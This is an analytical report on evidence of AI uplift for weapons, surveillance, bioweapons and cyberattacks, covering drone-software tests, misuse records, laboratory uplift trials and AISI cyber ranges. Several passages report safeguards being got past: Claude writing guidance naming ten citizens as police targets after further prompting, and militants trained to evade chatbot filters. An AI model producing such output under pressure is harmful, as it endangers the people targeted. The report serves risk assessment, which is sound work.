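The weapons tests measured how well a model could write software to steer a small drone. The model received written instructions and a simulated aircraft, wrote the code, and revised it after seeing the results of each test flight. In one task the drone had to fly into a vehicle, and in another it had to drop objects within five metres of a target. The table gives success rates.

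| Task | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Hit a vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Hit the vehicle, all nine settings together | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Drop on a marked, stationary target | nearly all | 92% | nearly all | 83% | 92% |
| Drop on a slowly moving target | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | under half |
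| Drop on a weaving target in gusty wind | 28% | 4% | 7% | almost none | almost none |

The first task had nine settings, each with five trials of 12 launches, for a total of 540 launches per model. Opus 5 hit the vehicle 80% of the time in the easiest setting but only 20% of the time over all 540 launches, because no model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, taking evasive action or surrounded by decoys. The 20% depends on how many difficult settings Anthropic chose to include. With nine more that no model could solve, the same software would have scored 10%. Both figures also count the early launches, when the model was still correcting its mistakes, so the finished software's hit rate may have been higher.

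A third task was to reach a destination when satellite navigation might fail. Each model had 12 practice flights and then five new scored flights. With a normal signal, every model except Sonnet 5 usually stopped within a metre or two of the destination. When the simulator cut the signal, Opus 5 got within five metres on about a third of its flights, while Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 ended up more than 100 metres away. No model succeeded in the hardest setting, in which the signal was false.

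### Why Anthropic calls the results a floor

In all of these tests the models worked alone, and Anthropic says it did not measure uplift directly. The company nevertheless describes the results as "a floor rather than a ceiling". In the drone tests, the models had no internet access, ready-made solutions or person to spot their mistakes, and a motivated group would have all of these. Anthropic similarly suspects that its restrictions on the Twitter test lowered the scores, though it is cautious about testing this further.

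The argument is convincing for the step that Anthropic tested, but less so for the whole pathway to harm. If a model can write working flight software for the simulator by itself, the same model with a competent engineer should be able to do at least as well. But the simulator's images were much simpler than a real camera's, so software that works there might fail outdoors. Someone also has to get the parts, build the aircraft and test it, and Anthropic expects materials and manufacturing equipment to remain a constraint for now. The results therefore do not establish a minimum number of real attacks that would succeed.

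Uplift can also be small when the floor is high. Anthropic mentions that some drones already in use carry a separate component that tracks the target. A group that can buy this component gains little from a model that writes an inferior substitute, but a group that can't buy it might gain a great deal. The evaluation makes neither comparison, so it doesn't show which case is more common.

Anthropic also designed, ran and scored these tests itself, and it cites the results in support of policies it favours, such as protecting democracies' lead in advanced chips. This doesn't justify dismissing the scores, but it makes outside replication more valuable. An actual uplift study of photo location would be fairly safe and cheap. Volunteers could provide their own photos, and analysts with and without a model could try to work out where each was taken.

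### What records of use add

Anthropic's main answer to doubts about simulation is that people already use its models for this kind of work. Its threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the same day, covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Besides cyberattacks, scams and other misuse, the report describes six cases involving conventional weapons (three from China, two from Russia and one from Yemen).

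The Yemeni group had the most ambitious plans. It was working on a guided rocket and two missile programmes, one with a target range of more than 2,000 km. It used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, but the test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why.

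In one Russian case, a small freelance team used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded it onto real circuit boards. A Chinese researcher built software for planning attacks on air defences and, halfway through the project, changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Another Chinese user drafted a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes. The last two cases involved buying restricted goods for Russian customers and collecting information on foreign energy weapons.

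The four groups that developed weapons already had relevant expertise and access to hardware, unlike the novices in OpenAI's High threshold. AI mainly saved them engineering labour, and the material constraints that would stop an amateur hindered them less.

In Mali, a single consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. In China, an office that reports on religious groups used Claude to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that had once taken many teams of analysts. Iranian units used Claude to make surveillance tools, including a browser extension that secretly collected people's identities from social networks. Anthropic also banned an account linked to a commercial vendor that was profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf, and found no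 sign that the vendor had moved beyond the pilot stage.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI makes state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. None of these surveillance operations used the Mythos models, which scored highest on the photograph test. For surveillance, the top evaluation score may matter less than whether an older, cheaper model is already good enough.

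These records show that real groups have tried to use AI for these purposes and that some of them got substantial help. Like other usage logs, they do not show how much difference the AI made. Anthropic discusses uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth, but without a comparison group, its assessment rests on its investigators' judgement. Without AI, the Mali system might have taken a team of programmers another year, or the consultant might never have finished it.

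How Anthropic chose its cases also limits what readers can infer. The company says they are its most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. It can see only its own customers and reports only those it caught. Three of the six weapons cases come from China, but this could reflect where such work is common, where Anthropic looks hardest, or which users are worst at hiding. The report covers only activity that breaks Anthropic's rules, so it leaves out authorised military work, which was a large part of Khlaaf and colleagues' concern.

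Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge, relied on interviews rather than company logs for a study published on 10 July 2026. She conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria. According to Premium Times, they told her that both of the group's factions had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots to plan attacks, fix weapons, organise supplies and help design explosives. They said that foreign Islamic State fighters introduced the tools from about 2023, supplied laptops and paid subscriptions, and taught selected commanders how to get around the chatbots' safeguards. Both factions set up special units to manage access and train others.

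ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* notes that earlier research had mostly found terrorists using AI for propaganda and recruitment. In France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Graig Klein of Leiden University, who also studies jihadist groups, says the interviews support what his own work had begun to uncover.

Premium Times reviewed the 93-page study and found no chat logs or forensic evidence in it. Juelich acknowledges that she could not corroborate several claims. She cautions that her study can't determine whether AI measurably improved the group's operations, only that former members believed it did. They may be right, but people who have spent months learning a new tool tend to think well of it. All 27 had left the group and were willing to talk to a researcher, and the sample necessarily excludes any fighters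 who died after following a chatbot's bad advice.

CSIS cautions that such use may not spread far, because many terrorist groups have little money and few engineers, and they often prefer simple, dependable methods. These are reasons to doubt that groups will adopt elaborate AI-controlled weapons, but much weaker reasons to doubt that they will use a chatbot to repair a rifle or plan a supply route. HSToday's *Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Terrorism by Expanding Existing Threats* describes a policy brief with the similar view that AI will have its greatest effect by making ordinary activities faster and cheaper, an effect that an assessment limited to spectacular new attacks would miss.

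The interviews also suggest that a lone beginner with a chatbot is a poor model of a terrorist group. The former members said Boko Haram had trainers, paid accounts and staff who specialised in AI. Juelich wants developers to include conflict researchers in their safety assessments because technical tests alone can't capture how such groups make decisions.

### What the wider scope changed

The company thresholds and US laws were not designed to count the kind of harm that surveillance causes. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented the detention and abduction of opposition figures and journalists by Malian security services. A system that helps security services find such people could do great damage without causing 50 deaths in one incident. Its users also differ from those in most assessments, because they are officials and contractors with legal powers, large databases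 and plenty of time.

The best-documented change in safeguards came from records of misuse. Anthropic says it introduced new classifiers after it found people using Claude for weapons development. These automatic filters detect and block requests about such work. Anthropic presents the evaluations as evidence that the filters are necessary, but it sets no score at which it would have to restrict a model. Even if a future Claude hit the vehicle in every setting, the evaluation itself would not commit the company to do anything.

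Anthropic banned the accounts it found being used for surveillance and says it is improving its detection and training. Its safeguards had been inconsistent. In one Chinese case, Claude refused to produce a report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named 10 private citizens as targets for police control. In the main Iranian case, Claude rejected explicit requests to profile people, but its safeguards let through many requests for software to profile them. The Russian buyer was hard to detect because each request for a price or a supplier looked like ordinary business.

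Bans also have limited effect once the software exists. The Malian platform runs on local computers with other models, and the Yemeni group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude. Klein told Axios that some users switch to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards become too much trouble.

The test scores suggest that this matters more for surveillance than for drones. Kimi K3 was far behind Opus 5 at guiding a drone, so losing access to Claude would be a setback for someone who needed that software. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, was much closer to Opus 5 at linking accounts and at locating people from their posts. For those tasks, another of Khlaaf and colleagues' proposals, restricting the flow of personal data, looks more useful than filters on a single company's models. It would leave every model with less to search, including those that no company controls.

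## Actors and steps in biological uplift studies

Anthropic's tests of targeting and drone software had no comparison group of people working without AI, but several biological studies did. In one, novices with chatbots were more than three times as accurate on difficult biology problems as novices without them. In another, novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, and slightly fewer finished the main tasks with chatbots than without. These results can both be right because the studies covered different steps and measured success differently.

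### One step in depth or the whole pathway

A biological attack takes many steps, including planning, getting materials, laboratory work and release. Researchers can follow people through as many of these steps as is safe, or study one step closely. Suppose a project has five steps, and a beginner who reaches any step has a 50% chance of completing it. The chance of finishing all five is 0.5^5, or about 3%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 60%, the chance of finishing rises to 0.6^5, or about 8%. Researchers who studied only one step would measure a 1.2-fold increase in success, while the chance of completing the project would increase about 2.5-fold.

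Testing one step can also mislead in the other direction, as in the tractor example, where a large gain in diagnosis hardly changed the number of repairs. (The percentages above are made up, and real steps are not independent, since a person who is good at one is often good at the next.)

Following the whole pathway avoids both mistakes but leaves few successes to compare. In the five-step example, with 75 people in each group, about two would finish without AI and about six with it. A count of finishers also doesn't show where the others got stuck, or whether those with AI got further before getting stuck.

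*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) recommends dividing a procedure into segments and letting each participant try every segment, even after failing the one before. It reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees who had never done laboratory work attempted the same low-risk, three-day procedure. Five had only the internet, and the other five had the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. One person in the internet group and three in the ChatGPT group finished on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the difference between the groups fell from two people to one.

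Ten people are far too few to establish an effect, and experts gave hints to anyone who got stuck, so neither group was working alone. But the shrinking gap raises a question of scope for larger studies too, because the same model may give quite different amounts of help to an attacker who has one chance and one who has a whole year.

### Grading written plans

The early studies asked people only to plan an attack. In a 2023 exercise, three small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to do this, and the researchers concluded that such models would make dangerous pathogens accessible to people with little or no laboratory training. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, pointed out that the exercise had no baseline, so nobody knew what the same students could have found with a search engine.

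RAND added that comparison in a planning exercise published in 2024, which randomly assigned teams to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The 45 participants had varying knowledge of biology and chatbots. The teams with the model did not score significantly higher, according to Peppin and colleagues. OpenAI also found no significant gain that year in a study of 100 people, half of them biologists with PhDs. Both results are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI tested GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and RAND did not name its model.

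In 2025 Anthropic ran a trial in which participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. The group with only the internet scored 25% on average. Anthropic reported that the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high and the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high, which implies averages of roughly 63% and 42%.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an article for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) questioned the threshold Anthropic had set for this trial. Anthropic had said that an uplift of 5 times would mean "significant additional risk", but five times the baseline score of 25% is 125%. If a perfect plan scored 100%, the largest possible uplift was 4 times, and no model could have reached the threshold, however dangerous it was. Anthropic didn't publish the range of possible scores or the grading rules, so readers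 couldn't check whether 100% was the maximum.

Anthropic gave Opus 4 stricter protections as a precaution, without waiting for a fivefold result, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training. Ho and Berg thought this largely justified but objected that outsiders had to take the trial on trust. They doubted that the need to protect dangerous information explained all of the secrecy, since publishing the maximum score would not have helped anyone build a weapon.

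### Novices at a computer

For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers from Scale AI, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and two universities gave 57 novices problems from eight test sets. The problems had definite answers or scoring rules. The term "novice" covered two groups that did different work. Ten people had backgrounds such as English, psychology or film, and they answered written questions over two months, alternating between having AI and not having it. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one coding task, either with AI or without it.

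On 60 questions from the virologists' test of practical know-how, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. On a set about working with human pathogens, they scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it. Across all eight sets, novices were about 3.4 times as accurate with AI as without it, though the study reports this gain as 4.16 times.

Novices with AI also beat experts without AI on three of the four question sets with expert scores, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices could spend up to an hour and a half. On the virology test, the experts scored 22.2%, and the extra time may explain some of the novices' lead of about five points.

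The one clear exception to the overall gain was a long virology design task, on which people scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. The researchers had given every participant the scientific paper that the task relied on. They suspect that this removed the step where AI would have helped most, finding the right literature, and left participants to understand the paper. If so, a small change in the starting materials was enough to eliminate a large uplift.

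AI models working alone often outscored novices who used them. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. The study may therefore understate what AI makes possible on problems of this kind, since an attacker who copied the model's answers could have outscored most of the participants.

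The researchers also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They based this figure on what participants wrote about their work, so anyone who didn't mention safeguards counts as having had no difficulty.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how people perform in hands-on work. They ran the trial for Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences, so they probably knew more biology than the film and English graduates in the computer study.

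All participants had four hours of training in how to use language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to a group with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to a group with only the internet. They switched off the models' safety classifiers for the first group and blocked AI search summaries for the second. In an exit survey, four people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

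Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and the list of available materials included irrelevant ones, so participants had to work out what they needed. The five tasks ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid accurately to producing a stand-in virus. Three of them made up the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

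Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. Both rates were far below the roughly 40% with AI and 19% without it that the researchers had planned for. The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter and with AI more than doubling it. At Los Alamos, by contrast, Romero-Severson and colleagues could not distinguish the groups because too many people completed the procedure without AI.

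The results for individual tasks are more informative. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, but there may be none. The estimate applies to a single task, not to the whole sequence.

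The study then divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and counted how many people completed each. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so one early advantage can produce a lead at many later steps. It does suggest that the chatbots helped people get started, which a record of only who finished would not have shown.

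The trial covered more of the pathway than any of the planning or computer studies, but participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a single project. The researchers also supplied the DNA for the virus task, so participants could attempt it even if they had failed to assemble DNA, though not if they had failed to grow cells.

### Why the results don't fit on one scale

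| Study | Actor | Steps | Baseline | Models | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 45 people of mixed expertise, in teams | Planning | Internet | Not named | Graded plans | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Novices | Planning an acquisition | Internet | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | Graded plans | 2.53 times and 1.70 times |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 laboratory employees new to laboratory work | One three-day procedure | Internet, with expert hints | ChatGPT o1 | Finished at first attempt | 3 of 5 with AI, 1 of 5 without |
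| *LLM Novice Uplift* | 57 novices, alone | Problems at a computer | Internet without AI | Several, to mid-2025 | Correct answers | About 5% to 17%, reported as 4.16 times |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, alone | Core laboratory tasks | Internet without AI | Several, to August 2025 | Finished all three core tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without; about 1.4 times per task |

Whether computer problems rank above laboratory work in the last column depends on whether gains are compared by ratio or by difference. By ratio, the computer study shows a larger gain (3.4) than Anthropic's trial of Opus 4 (2.53) or cell growing in the Active Site trial (1.25). By difference, the gain is about 38 points in Anthropic's trial, 13.5 for cell growing, and 12 overall in the computer study.

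Using one formula for all of them wouldn't solve the problem, because a point means something different in each study. In the planning trials it reflects a grader's opinion of a document, in the computer study it is a share of answers, and in the laboratory study it is a share of people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, advises against comparing these estimates directly. It recommends that future studies report information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately.

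The results are also compatible with one another. With a chatbot, the same person could write a much better plan and answer three times as many questions correctly, then fail in the laboratory in the seventh week because the cells died.

### Who gains at which step

Neither laboratory study tested trained scientists, organised groups or states, so the following claims about those actors rest mostly on reasoning. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer. A scientist from a neighbouring field can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. An expert in the field already has most of that knowledge and mainly gains speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

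If this is right, a count of successes could miss most of what experts gain, since AI may mainly save them time on work they would have finished anyway. Hong and colleagues checked whether people with more biology experience benefited more when growing cells, and found no sign of it. But all their participants were beginners, so the result is only weak evidence about scientists.

Members of a group can divide the work, with one learning to get good answers from a chatbot while another practises at the bench and a third looks for materials. The Active Site trial blocked email and messaging and had everyone work alone, which suits the study of a lone attacker but leaves out the advantage of dividing the work. Romero-Severson and colleagues also kept their volunteers apart, for the same reason, but they say that a study of groups should let people work together. Former members of Boko Haram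 described trainers and special units for AI, and neither laboratory study could have detected the effect of such an arrangement.

An insider, such as a laboratory employee, already has equipment, materials and colleagues' trust, so the steps that stop an outsider may hardly matter. The Active Site participants were beginners with an insider's access, including a stocked laboratory and a list of supplies, and few real attackers would have that combination. A lone amateur would probably have done worse in both groups, and a disgruntled technician much better.

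States and well-funded groups can make more use of specialised AI tools that predict or design biological molecules. Peppin and colleagues wanted researchers to focus on these tools rather than on every general-purpose chatbot, although they thought the tools available in 2024 were too limited to pose much immediate danger. None of the five studies in the table tested such a tool.

According to SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, the first people to commit an AI-assisted biological attack will probably be those who could almost have done it already and needed a little extra help, rather than complete novices. That is a guess, but it is a good argument for running a laboratory trial with biology graduates. Novices are the natural choice for testing a threshold that mentions novices, but they may not be the most important group to watch.

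### Practised hands or correct advice

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If a lack of tacit knowledge is the main barrier to making a biological weapon, a chatbot could give perfect instructions and still not help a beginner much.

Peppin and colleagues argued in 2024 that getting information is only an early step towards a biological attack, and that an attacker also needs specialist training, equipment and materials. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. No study at the time had connected better information with success at the later steps, so they asked researchers to analyse the whole chain of steps. Some of the team worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, which would benefit from a finding that chatbots add little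 risk, but the request for whole-chain studies is sound regardless.

Jasper Götting of SecureBio disagrees about the value of information. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he contrasts typing a question and getting a complete answer with "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". The Active Site trial supports only part of this, because people with AI first requested DNA-assembly materials sooner than those without it but were about equally likely to request the right ones.

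Brent and McKelvey (2025) make the strongest case against the tacit-knowledge argument in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that safety assessments overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier and so create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out difficult chemical work to build a bomb. They also report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a demanding virological procedure in long conversations. They conclude that language models can put the important elements of success into words.

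The Norwegian case is evidence that a determined person can get past a skill barrier. But he did it before chatbots existed, so people as determined as he was may have a higher baseline than student volunteers and less to gain from AI. It is also a single case, chosen because it succeeded, and making explosives is different from keeping biological material alive.

The conversations are stronger evidence of what models know than of what novices can do. Brent and McKelvey chose the questions and judged the answers themselves, whereas a novice may not know what to ask. Their paper appeared seven weeks before the Active Site results, although *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes it as a later analysis. The Active Site trial used newer models than Brent and McKelvey did, so older technology can't explain why the novices did so much less well than the conversations would suggest.

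The researchers had expected novices to find growing cells hard, because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Far fewer people completed the DNA assembly, where much of the difficulty was choosing the correct materials. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. This fits Brent and McKelvey's view that success doesn't depend on tacit knowledge alone, but not their confidence in the models' guidance.

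In 2026 SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the chatbots to find out why AI had not helped more. They found that the models often gave incorrect advice, which suggests that more than a lack of practical skill held novices back, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Joe Torres, who helped lead the trial, also says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

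Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with chatbots came to think them less helpful, while participants without them became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. This is some evidence that tacit knowledge matters, since a video can show a movement that is hard to describe in words.

The two barriers are hard to separate completely, because bad advice does the most damage to people who lack the experience to recognise it. A beginner could lose a week following a wrong recommendation that a trained biologist might reject at once.

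It still matters which barrier is larger, because that affects how uplift will change as models improve. If practical skill is the main obstacle, more knowledgeable chatbots will help beginners only a little, at least until robots can do the handling. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a robotic system, guided by language models, that already grows cells about as well as people do by hand. If wrong advice is the main obstacle, each more accurate model could raise uplift even if users' skills stay the same. The transcript analysis makes the second possibility harder to dismiss, so a null result from 2025 offers little reassurance about later models.

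### What question sets can add

Laboratory trials are too slow to run before every release, so developers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a computer can mark. Ho and Berg reviewed eight developers in June 2025 and found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They found no published biological evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

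Ho and Berg's main criticism was that high scores are difficult to interpret. Models were already close to perfect on most of the public benchmarks, including some designed to test practical laboratory knowledge. A low score would have been reassuring, but a high one might mean that amateurs were close to being able to make a weapon, or only that the questions were easier than making one. For example, one benchmark tests whether a model can find a mistake inserted into a published laboratory procedure, but a real attacker could look up the correct version.

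They had a higher opinion of the virology test, which covers practical problems that people can't easily solve by searching, but it doesn't measure whether someone can obtain or handle equipment. They concluded that the existing evaluations gave no strong evidence that chatbots enable amateurs to make biological weapons, mostly because the evaluations revealed so little. They did not conclude that the danger was small.

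SecureBio, which developed the virology test, concedes most of these criticisms but still defends benchmarks. It ranks them above purely theoretical arguments and below laboratory trials, and values them because they make models easy to compare. It also argues that benchmarks can help rule out a danger, because if evaluators try hard to get the best out of a model and it still lacks some necessary knowledge, it probably can't pass that knowledge on to a user.

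When SecureBio published the virology test, the leading model scored 43.8%, about twice the experts' average. Hindustan Times reports scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models. With scores this high, the test can no longer support a claim that a model knows too little to help. SecureBio also warns that missing a real danger would do far more harm than raising a false alarm, so even a poor score needs careful checking.

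The first use of a benchmark can cost more than a laboratory trial, but reusing it is cheaper than running another trial. SecureBio says that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, compared with millions for a large enough trial. An organiser of the Active Site trial, writing for METR, gives its cost as $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another widely used biology benchmark. The saving comes mainly from reuse because putting the questions to another model is cheap, while another trial needs another 150 people and another summer.

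SecureBio and Romero-Severson et al. both propose combining the two methods. Researchers would run an occasional large trial, identify exactly where AI helped or misled people, and turn those points into test questions for later models. The Active Site transcripts would be a good source of such questions. If a model in 2025 sent novices to the wrong supplies, evaluators can give a new model the same request and see whether it makes the same mistake. They would have to keep the novices' own wording, however clumsy, because an expert's rewrite would test how the model responds to a different actor.

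### Laboratory evidence on newer models

No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with 2026 models. The Active Site trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The trial's 5.2% result therefore mostly reflects models from the first half of 2025.

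Newer models score better on the virology test, so they would plausibly give novices fewer wrong answers, but nobody knows how many more novices would finish the laboratory tasks as a result. In the 2025 trial, people who used the models more heavily were not noticeably more likely to succeed at growing cells, so access to a better model may not be enough if novices still ask poor questions. A specialised biology model, or one that watches through a camera and corrects a user's technique, would need its own trial.

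SecureBio says that Active Site plans further trials to cover other threats and address the weaknesses of its first design. Even with a trial every year, the newest models would usually have come out after the latest one. Repeating one part of the 2025 trial with the same tasks and the same kind of participants would help, because a difference in results could then be attributed to the models.

A much larger laboratory effect would still not translate directly into attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

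## Cyberattacks and harm caused by AI agents without an attacker

Cyber evaluations can cover a whole attack, because researchers can let an AI model attack a simulated computer network as often as they like. Biological evaluations are limited to a few steps, since researchers can't let volunteers carry out an attack from start to finish. Most cyber evaluations have no human participants, because an AI agent (a model that runs commands and reacts to the results) can attempt the attack by itself.

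### Separate tasks and a complete attack

The standard cyber test is a capture-the-flag task, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a practice system to retrieve hidden text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked their cyber abilities since 2023, and its tests include capture-the-flag tasks. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025.

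AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts.

A high score on separate tasks is weak evidence of how often a model will finish a long attack. If a model had a 73% chance at each of 32 steps and only one try at each, it would finish about once in 24,000 attempts. It would need a 96% chance at every step to finish 3 times in 10, and about 98% to finish 6 times in 10. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry them, so these figures are only a rough guide.

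AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later saved version (checkpoint) of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, chance could explain the increase from the earlier checkpoint's 3. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation focused on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement because the earlier checkpoint had never completed it. The earlier checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its attempts didn't measure its ability to attack industrial equipment.

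The two kinds of test can also rank models differently. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, half as many as the newer Mythos Preview.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models, based *CyScenarioBench*, a set of complete attack scenarios, on a similar observation. It finds that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular concludes that testing only separate tasks underestimates the operational risk. But those failures suggest the opposite, since a model that can't combine its skills is less dangerous than its task scores imply.

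Results also depend on whether researchers test a chatbot or an agent. In an earlier RAND study, people attempted capture-the-flag tasks with chatbots from 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder tasks, even with eight hours. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

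Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code now has these abilities. This is plausible because their prompts contained almost no cyber knowledge, but they ran the agent themselves rather than observing novices. One model also saved time by building on what another had already done to the target, so not every solution started from scratch. Despite these limits, the null result from 2025 was a poor guide to what beginners could do with the agents of April 2026.

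### The defences that simulations leave out

The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools, and it did not penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also began with access to the network, so the test did not cover breaking in. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks by itself, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

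AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved it.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Route to the goal | Planted by the designers | None planted |
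| Starting point | Inside the network | Further inside than AISI intended, because of a set-up error |
| Automated defences | None | Several, including software that watches each computer for signs of attack |
| Security staff | None | None |
| Result | Newer Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra finished 12 of 12, and GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs |

GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. It had also turned off one of the network's protections because that protection did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

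AISI treats the result as a minimum because larger budgets or a human guide could improve it. Anthropic made the same argument about its drone tests, and the argument has a similar limit here. Better tools would help the model, but the set-up error had already given it an advantage that a real attacker might not have.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he also said, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026), that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The lack of a security team in the simulation is little reassurance for a company with weak controls and nobody monitoring its alarms.

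### What attackers actually use AI for

Records of misuse show which parts of an attack people hand over to AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched 13,873 observed actions to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of intrusion tactics.

Most of the use came early in an attack. About two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malicious software, and 84% used it to help avoid detection. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

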